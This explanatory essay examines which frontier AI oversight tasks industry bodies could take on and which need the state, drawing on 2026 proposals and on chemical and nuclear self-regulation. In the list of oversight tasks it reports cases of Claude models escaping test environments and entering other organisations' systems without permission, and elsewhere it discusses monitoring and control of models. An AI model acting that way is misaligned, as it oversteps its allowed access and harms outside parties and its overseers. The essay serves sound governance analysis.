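# Which AI safety oversight tasks can be handed to industry bodies and which need the state

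## The oversight tasks, the kinds of body and the proposals of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes models that can reason through complex problems, write software and power agents, which are programs that use digital tools on their own. The main American builders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2026, these companies and the United States government argued over who should oversee the models. Much of the argument concerned industry bodies, which are private organizations that the companies run or pay for.

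The United States settled versions of this question long ago for brokers, power companies and hospitals. Private bodies do part of the oversight in each industry, backed by a government agency. This is delegation when the state gives a public task to a private body and keeps the power to review the work or take the task back. A government can let an industry write its own rules and still punish violations itself, so it makes sense to examine the tasks one at a time.

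### Six tasks

- Writing standards. A standard is a written requirement or test method against which someone judges a model or a company. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, imagines one: a company whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must submit the results of further safety tests before release.
- Auditing. An audit is an outside check of whether a company does what a standard, a law or its own policy says. An auditor might examine whether a company's monitoring really catches a model that tries to leave its test environment. An evaluation is something else, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how well it exploits software flaws.
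- Accrediting auditors. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor, laboratory or institution is competent and independent. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a firm that sells consulting to an AI company may also audit it.
- Collecting incident reports. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts. The task is to make sure such accounts reach someone who can compare them and act.
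- Enforcing rules. This takes coercive power, the legal ability to compel evidence, impose penalties or bar a company from the market without its consent. An enforcer could fine a company that released a model before finishing the required tests.
- Approving releases. Someone says yes or no before the public gets the model. The US government came close to this in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before it released its Sol model, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

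The most obvious weakness of an industry body is its lack of coercive power. An expert committee without legal powers may write an excellent test, but it cannot make an unwilling company run it. Legitimacy is a separate issue. A body has legitimacy when the public has grounds to accept its decisions as rightly made, whether or not they are correct. People may see no reason why the companies' appointees should decide which risks everyone else runs, however good the appointees' judgment. Critics also worry about capture, where an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, though this can happen to public agencies too.

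### Four kinds of body

A voluntary body is an industry body that companies can join or leave freely and that has no legal power over them. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, is an existing example in AI. It coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas wrote that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it by April 2026.

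A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The best-known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals from its decisions. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can then appeal to a federal court. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

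The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does comparable work for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) points out that the SEC and FERC hold different powers over their SROs. The SEC can delete, add to or cancel an SRO's rules. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. An industry could therefore stall more easily under FERC's arrangement.

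Hospitals work under a looser arrangement. The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, inspects hospitals and accredits those that pass. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, accepts this accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its health and safety conditions. The Commission does not fine hospitals, but its accreditation matters because the state ties funding to it.

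The last kind is the public agency, such as the SEC itself. The closest equivalent in AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models but does not regulate the companies. Public agencies have the strongest claim to coercive power. They also change direction with elections, especially now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas counts this in favor of an SRO, whose board the president could not remove.

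| Body | Who pays | Who must join or obey | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary body) | Member companies | Nobody | No outside authority |
| FINRA (SRO) | Brokerage firms, through fees | Every brokerage firm that trades securities | The SEC, then federal courts |
| NERC (SRO) | Electricity users, through charges that FERC approves | Owners, operators and users of the main power grid | FERC, then federal courts |
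| Joint Commission (private accreditor) | Hospitals, through fees | Nobody; a hospital may choose another approved accreditor or a state inspection | The Medicare agency, which can inspect for itself and withdraw its recognition |
| SEC (public agency) | Congress, which recovers the cost from fees on the industry | Everyone whom securities law covers | Congress, the president and the courts |

### From April to July: proposals for a supervised body

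In April 2026 Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI. He argued that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers, so no company will do this alone. He also argued that officials lack the inside knowledge to write good rules and cannot pay the salaries that would attract people who have it. An SRO would bind all the competitors and let their own experts draft the rules.

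In his design, Congress would set up a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, and the companies would fund it through fees. Small rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency would have a limited time to suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and agency approval within months. A company that broke the rules would face fines or the suspension of its model, and in extreme cases a ban on operating.

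By June the government was restricting models case by case. Anthropic and OpenAI called its interventions excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, and informal negotiations had ended the restrictions by late July. Also in June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called it "FARO", according to Thomas. It wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, Google proposed, each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. OpenAI's paper presented CAISI as the core of expertise to build around. Anthropic's paper proposed a combination of financial triggers to determine which companies count as frontier developers.

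Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay proposing a standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. The industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and the US national laboratories on test methods for areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

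Days later it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. His plan would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC, as FINRA does, and would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan left much undecided, including which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, treated an agreement between the industry and the administration on a FINRA-style regulator as close.

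Thomas returned to the subject on July 30 and found enforcement the least developed part of all these proposals. Their sponsors roughly agreed that models should meet standards before release, but none had described who would check compliance or what would happen when a company disputed a finding or broke a rule. He suggested that the SRO's own staff audit companies throughout a model's life, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. The supervising agency would keep the power to enforce directly, mainly for major violations.

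He had also changed his mind on some points since April, each time in a way that would weaken the influence of individual companies. Instead of each having its own seat on the board, the companies would jointly elect a minority of the governors, possibly after a transition period. The money would come from a charge on providers of computing power rather than from the fees on AI companies he had first suggested. The supervising agency would grow out of CAISI because the SEC, despite its experience with SROs, lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats.

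For now, Thomas would count as a frontier developer any company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more floating point operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic. Only a handful of models on the market exceed that figure. It measures the scale of training and only indirectly what a model can do, so he expects a test of capability to replace it. He would have the supervising agency decide which companies qualify, because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and established companies would set the criteria to suit themselves.

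### September: a body without the government

The federal plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says this was because a draft White House executive order won too little support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Both articles retell the same report, and both explanations may be right, since officials had less reason to back an order that two powerful executives disliked. According to 李, the White House afterwards told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government went further.

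OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body by early September, before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on September 12 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, as Hadas Gold writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two companies, in a statement included in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

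On September 24 the plan got a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies meant to set it up themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They still took FINRA as the model, but FINRA's authority over brokers comes from a law that requires them to join and a government agency that backs its decisions. SAFA would have neither, so in the terms used above it would be a voluntary body.

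SAFA's planned work covers much of the list of tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of that work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Nobody had set out any enforcement powers for SAFA.

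Membership was also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, with open-model developers shut out of writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

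The candidates for SAFA's leading posts suggest that the companies wanted people with standing in Washington. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Well-known leaders may help a private body win public acceptance, but they do not give it any power over a company that stays out.

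### The White House accord of September 29

Five days after the news of SAFA, Trump and six companies signed a different document at the White House. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump has adopted for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes as follows:

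1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
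3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Only the third layer involves anyone from outside the company. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

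Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took him to be treating the matter as finished. Zuckerberg, who had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body, also helped to shape the pledge that the White House adopted. He began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Ashley Gold (2026) for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*.

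Ro Khanna (2026), the congressman who represents Silicon Valley, objected that the pledge has no penalties and no timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw the pledge as in many ways a positive step and a path toward a standard of self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

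The accord has wider industry support than SAFA, including from Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but it mainly calls for internal controls at each company and one outside audit. SAFA has three sponsors but covers much more work, including auditor qualifications and incident rules. Neither plan specifies who would punish a company that broke its commitments, and neither gives anyone the authority to stop a release.

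A statute could supply both, but Duball reported that at the end of September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological advances had overtaken the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Thomas had suggested a way to set up a supervised body in the meantime, without waiting for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that met CAISI-approved standards. That would give an industry body some leverage over companies that want government contracts, but no power to compel those that don't. Some states, including California, have gone further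 and put legal duties on frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) examines California's choices in implementing its 2025 law, SB 53.

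## Whether an industry can police itself without coercion

SAFA and the White House accord both leave compliance to the companies. Economists and sociologists have argued for decades over whether such arrangements can work, and much of their evidence comes from the chemical and nuclear power industries.

### Pressure without legal force

Coercive power works whether or not a company agrees to it. A voluntary body can write fines into its membership contract, but a company that dislikes a fine can resign. Even when members are willing to accept penalties, antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may go in penalizing one another for breaking a collective agreement, as King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

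An industry body without coercive powers can still influence its members through peer pressure. Executives dislike looking bad in front of other executives they know, so the body can get results just by showing them how their companies compare. This depends on the executives caring, and the body can't use it to obtain a document that a company would rather keep private.

Customers, investors and employees may leave a company with a reputation for carelessness, but they have to find out about it first, and an industry body can interfere. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models customers who can control an agent either through its reputation or through investigations of fraud. When the agents set up their own investigative body, its investigations can displace reputational penalties and may leave customers worse off.

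Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But a rich company can go uninsured unless the law requires it to have cover, and then the coercion comes from the state.

### Why members prefer a lax body

The argument against relying on self-policing alone is that an industry body is likely to be lax unless it faces pressure from outside the industry. When the body tightens its rules, its members need more staff, face delays and lose sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant. The members also control how strict the body is, because they fund it and choose its board.

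Each member also has a reason to let the others do the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a careless company bears only part of the damage it causes. King and Lenox describe two further problems. Poor performers may join because membership makes them look like everyone else, and after an accident they can cite it as evidence that they took care. Members may also adopt the rules on paper and skip the expensive part.

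Other scholars find this too pessimistic, and King and Lenox present their arguments fairly. Shame can change a chief executive's behavior when fines are unavailable. Managers who work under a code for years may come to share its aims. Some companies do badly only because they don't know how to do better, and they can learn at association meetings. Industries also have a motive to police themselves, since the public tends to judge them as a group. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations have taken on this role only in industries that citizens and officials distrust or regard as inherently unsafe.

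Fear of losing a reputation is a weaker motive for self-regulation than fear of losing a livelihood. Fishermen who overfish soon run out of fish, whereas a chemical company that pollutes mostly loses goodwill. King and Lenox point out that the company's trade association can win back that goodwill by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

### How a government threat changes the body's choice

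*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this suspicion formally. A customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment that may turn out well or badly. Only the agent sees the result, so a dishonest agent can report a good result as bad and keep the difference. Investigations and fines can prevent this. Without them, customers have to promise the agent so large a share of any good result that stealing isn't worth it.

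The order of moves matters. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The industry body decides what share of the bad results that agents report it will investigate.
2. The government sees this rate and decides whether to add investigations of its own. Its investigations cost more because officials have less access to information.
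3. Customers, who know both rates and pay for the investigations, decide whether to invest and what share to offer the agent.
4. The agent reports a result, and investigators check some of the bad ones.

In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the industry body maximizes the welfare of its members, the agents, while the government looks after the customers. If the government stays out, the body investigates rarely, which forces customers to offer the agents a large share. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives otherwise competitive agents substantial market power. The body still investigates sometimes, because too many customers would otherwise take their money elsewhere.

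The government's power to step in determines how strict an industry body is, even if the government never opens a case. Members would rather face the body's investigators than the government's, so the body investigates just enough to leave the government with nothing to add.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company saves $10 million by skipping a required safety test and faces a $40 million penalty if an inspector catches it. Skipping the test is profitable on average as long as the chance of an inspection is below 25 percent, because a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. If an industry body that nobody watches inspects 5 percent of the time, the expected penalty is $2 million, and the company comes out $8 million ahead on average.

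Now suppose the government wants an inspection rate of 30 percent and will carry out any inspections the body doesn't. An inspection costs a company $1 million in staff time if the body does it and $4 million if the government does. If the body stays at 5 percent, the government adds 25 points, and each company can expect to spend $1.05 million on inspections. If the body does all the inspecting, each company can expect to spend $300,000. The expected penalty for skipping the test is $12 million either way, so skipping it no longer pays. The body therefore raises its rate to 30 percent and has no reason to go higher.

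The size of the penalty matters as much as the inspection rate. The harshest penalty a voluntary body can usually impose is expulsion. If membership is worth $8 million to the company in this example, the company gains by skipping the test even if the body inspects it every time.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model in a Prague laboratory. One participant played the industry body and another played the government, and each could choose a zero, low or high rate of investigation. The table gives the payoffs in their main version, in which an investigation cost the government four times as much as it cost the industry body.

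| Rate the body chooses | Payoffs if the government stays out | Government's best reply | Payoffs after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Members 10, customers 1 | 67% | Members 8, customers 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, customers 7 | A further 32% | Members 10, customers 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, customers 13 | No investigations | Members 11, customers 13 |

The body does best at 32 percent without a government and at 67 percent with one, where the customers' payoff is nearly twice as high. In the last few of ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent of the pairs played as the theory predicts, compared with the 11 percent expected if they had chosen at random. Van Koten and Ortmann count this as support for the model, but the support is moderate because the participants could see the payoffs and many of those playing the body still chose badly.

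The threat also depends on whether the government can see how strict the body really is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) changes the model so that the body can announce one rate and carry out another, and the truth comes out only afterwards. The good outcome then collapses because the government can't trust the announcement. It does all the investigating itself, at higher cost, while the body does none. In van Koten's experiments with 216 participants, 75 to 85 percent of pairs reached this result in the last rounds. He suggests a fairly light remedy, in which somebody checks that the body does what it announced and punishes it if it doesn't.

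A more basic difficulty in applying this to AI is that the victims in the model are customers, who know the risks and can take their money elsewhere. That is why even an unwatched body investigates now and then. Someone who falls ill because a stranger used an AI model to make a pathogen was probably never the developer's customer. An industry body has less reason to protect such people than a brokers' association has to protect investors, so self-policing in AI probably works less well than the model suggests.

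### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s.

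Members accepted ten principles and six codes with a total of more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how a company should organize itself but did not specify results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied it.

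King and Lenox could test the program because federal law has required American factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They used these reports to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

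The companies in the program were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990 because companies outside the program began improving faster, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned outside attention toward the companies that had not joined.

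King and Lenox are more confident that the program did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When they used a stricter method, which looks at whether a company changed after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left, so this method had little data. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

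*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses the main weakness in the evidence, which is that companies choose whether to join. If those that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, the program will look worse than it is. To correct for this, they used facts about a company's other plants. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. In a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. Some of their estimates showed membership raising toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they later estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted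 pollution by 15.9 percent on average.

The same two researchers found a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

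So the same program, with the same members and no penalties, seems to have helped prevent accidents but failed to reduce pollution. This is most likely because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a company that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to use that knowledge. It has less reason to do so with pollution, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

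The association's members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 an activist group tested this by telephoning 192 of their plants with nine questions. Only 58 percent responded, and few of those answered everything. In 1996 the association tightened the program by introducing reviews by industry peers, but these were not audits and did not look for violations. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, just 25 percent of the plants were willing and able to share the information. In 2002 the association approved certification by outside auditors, which became compulsory from 2005, with renewal every three years. Andrew King, who co-wrote the early study, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the pair's research with a direct role in improving the program.

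It is unclear whether the auditors made a difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, compared 1,460 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. They suspect that self-interest had already led plants to take the necessary safety measures. The program's earlier advantage on accidents had also faded by then, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. The early findings on pollution conflict. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which members cut their pollution more than other plants did after certification began, while another preliminary analysis found no significant change. Outside certification is a sensible fix for a program in which companies assess themselves, but the chemical industry's experience doesn't prove that it is enough.

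### Nuclear power's peer inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a much better example for defenders of self-policing. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know which shortcuts to look for. The team watches the operators at work, writes up the weaknesses it finds and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The reports and ratings stay confidential so that staff will speak openly. However, the chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how the plants compare, and an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others, whose businesses it puts at risk.

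Financial incentives add to the pressure of embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant concerned.

INPO can strongly influence even large companies without any legal power over them. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, which helped push out the company's chairman and president early in 1988. But the NRC had already closed the plant, and the owner needed the agency's permission to reopen it.

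American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of their capacity around 1980. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90 percent, and emergency shutdowns have become far rarer. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO in 1994, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's contribution is difficult to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers also have no group of non-members to compare with INPO's members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem in other concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins a program at the same time.

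In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, and INPO's visiting teams had missed it.

The NRC had also missed it, and had let the plant postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. In response, INPO could revise its guidance and press the company to change its management, while the NRC kept the reactor closed for two years. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case after admitting that its employees had misled the NRC. Peer review also depends on plant staff telling reviewers the truth, but INPO could not have prosecuted anyone for lying.

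King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why self-regulation worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals. Nuclear power had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. The industry also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to close. King and Lenox infer that industry bodies may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and close enough to know what is going on. King later added that the more effective programs also give members a forum for negotiating new rules.

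### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has few companies. Six signed the White House accord, and most of their chief executives know one another, whereas INPO began with several dozen utilities. An agreement among so few is at least easy to negotiate and monitor. However, the group could grow, because any company with enough money and chips can train a frontier model without an industry body's permission, while a nuclear plant cannot open without a license from the NRC.

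Competition is the largest difference. When INPO started, most of its members were local monopolies whose prices were set by state officials. A utility in Ohio could explain its maintenance mistakes to one in Georgia without losing a customer. AI developers sell similar products to the same people, and a delay of a few months can lose them a lead. They also guard the details of how they train their models, which are often what an inspector would need. Self-policing can work despite competition. Many American reactors have had to compete on price since the late 1990s, and they kept running well. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for a safety problem, so careful operation is usually profitable, whereas an AI company can earn a great deal from a model before its dangers appear.

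INPO's members also faced no foreign competition, because a reactor abroad could not take an American plant's customers. AI developers in China and elsewhere can offer their models to Americans, sometimes as free downloads, and would gain customers if an American industry body held its members back. This gives members a strong argument against any strict rule, and sometimes they make it sincerely. Given this competition, it makes sense that Google wants federal rules to cover foreign models, but only a government could enforce such rules.

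A disaster with one AI company's model could turn the public against all AI companies and bring harsh laws. Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, but those that joined Responsible Care cut pollution no faster than before. Nuclear operators were tied together financially as well as by reputation, whereas no law makes Google contribute to the damages if a model from xAI causes a catastrophe.

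The split between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI too. An AI company itself loses money when thieves copy its model or when its agent deletes a customer's files. It therefore has good reason to learn from competitors how to prevent such losses, and a voluntary body could be quite useful for this. When a model helps someone who is planning a biological attack, the harm is more like pollution, because the victims are strangers to the company and it may be impossible to trace the attack to a particular model.

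An AI company's safety performance is also harder to measure than a nuclear plant's. A plant's emergency shutdowns are easy to count, and everyone agrees that fewer is better, although Davis-Besse shows that a plant can keep running while a serious danger develops unnoticed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and tests for them remain immature. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty technical ways to monitor AI models in use, verify what they are doing or enforce limits on them. Providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of these commercially, but Ansari judges them reliable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. An industry body could use them with members who want to comply, but those members need the least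 oversight.

Outsiders can't easily judge an AI industry body's work. King and Lenox were able to expose the failings of Responsible Care because the government had forced chemical plants to publish their emissions each year, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. Frontier AI has no comparable public record.

Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, thought self-regulation a useful first step but unlikely to be sufficient without government backing. They suggested an agency with the power to punish violations, or a licensing requirement for releasing models. The United States still has neither at the federal level, though the export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can take a model off the market.

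The White House has reportedly left the first move to the companies. The industry also moves first in DeMarzo's model, but there the government always reviews the body's choice and adds inspections if there are too few. Nobody in Washington has promised to do that for SAFA. Its founders can guess how strict they need to be to keep the government away, and while the president opposes legislation, they may not need to be very strict.

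## Writing standards

Before anyone can inspect an AI company, someone has to write down what the company must do. Most safety standards combine a method for measuring a danger with a threshold for how much of it is acceptable. With a speed limit, engineers work out how a radar gun should measure speed, but a legislature or city council sets the limit at 30 miles an hour. AI companies have a much better claim to write the methods than to set the thresholds.

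### The test and the pass mark

Suppose a standard requires a company to find out whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A tester could recruit 100 people without laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires similar skills, such as growing a safe virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the model with its safeguards switched off. If 5 of the 50 people without the model succeed and 11 of the 50 with it do, the model raises the success rate from 10 to 22 percent.

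Designing such a test takes several kinds of expertise. Virologists have to find a task that resembles the dangerous one without teaching it. Someone also has to know how to get the best performance out of the model, because clumsy instructions can make a dangerous model look safe. The company's engineers are usually best at this. Government laboratories know more about pathogens, and some of what they know is secret. A mixed group that includes company staff would probably produce the best design.

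None of these experts can tell from the data whether an increase of 12 percentage points is too much. The same model might help thousands of researchers develop vaccines, and somebody has to weigh that against a somewhat larger chance of a deliberate epidemic. The company earns money from the release while strangers bear most of the risk, so someone who answers to the public should make the decision.

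With only 50 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 26 points. If the standard allows an increase of up to 15 points, the model passes on the best estimate but fails on a cautious one. The standard therefore has to specify, as part of the threshold, which estimate a model must pass on.

A company can also loosen a threshold by changing the test method. If the participants get an afternoon instead of eight weeks, fewer people in both groups will succeed, and the measured increase will probably shrink. Whoever sets the threshold must understand the test well enough to notice such a change. This is difficult now because, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models become too capable for the tests, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may no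 longer be valid once a system changes.

American nuclear regulation separates the two parts fairly clearly. In 1986 the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Engineering societies later wrote a standard for calculating reactor risks, which the NRC reviewed and accepted with some qualifications.

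The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the funding too. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This goes further than keeping companies from setting thresholds, since deciding what counts as "tested" is partly a question of method.

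### The case for letting industry write the rules

The usual case for delegation is that companies know more than officials, can pay for good people and move faster than an agency.

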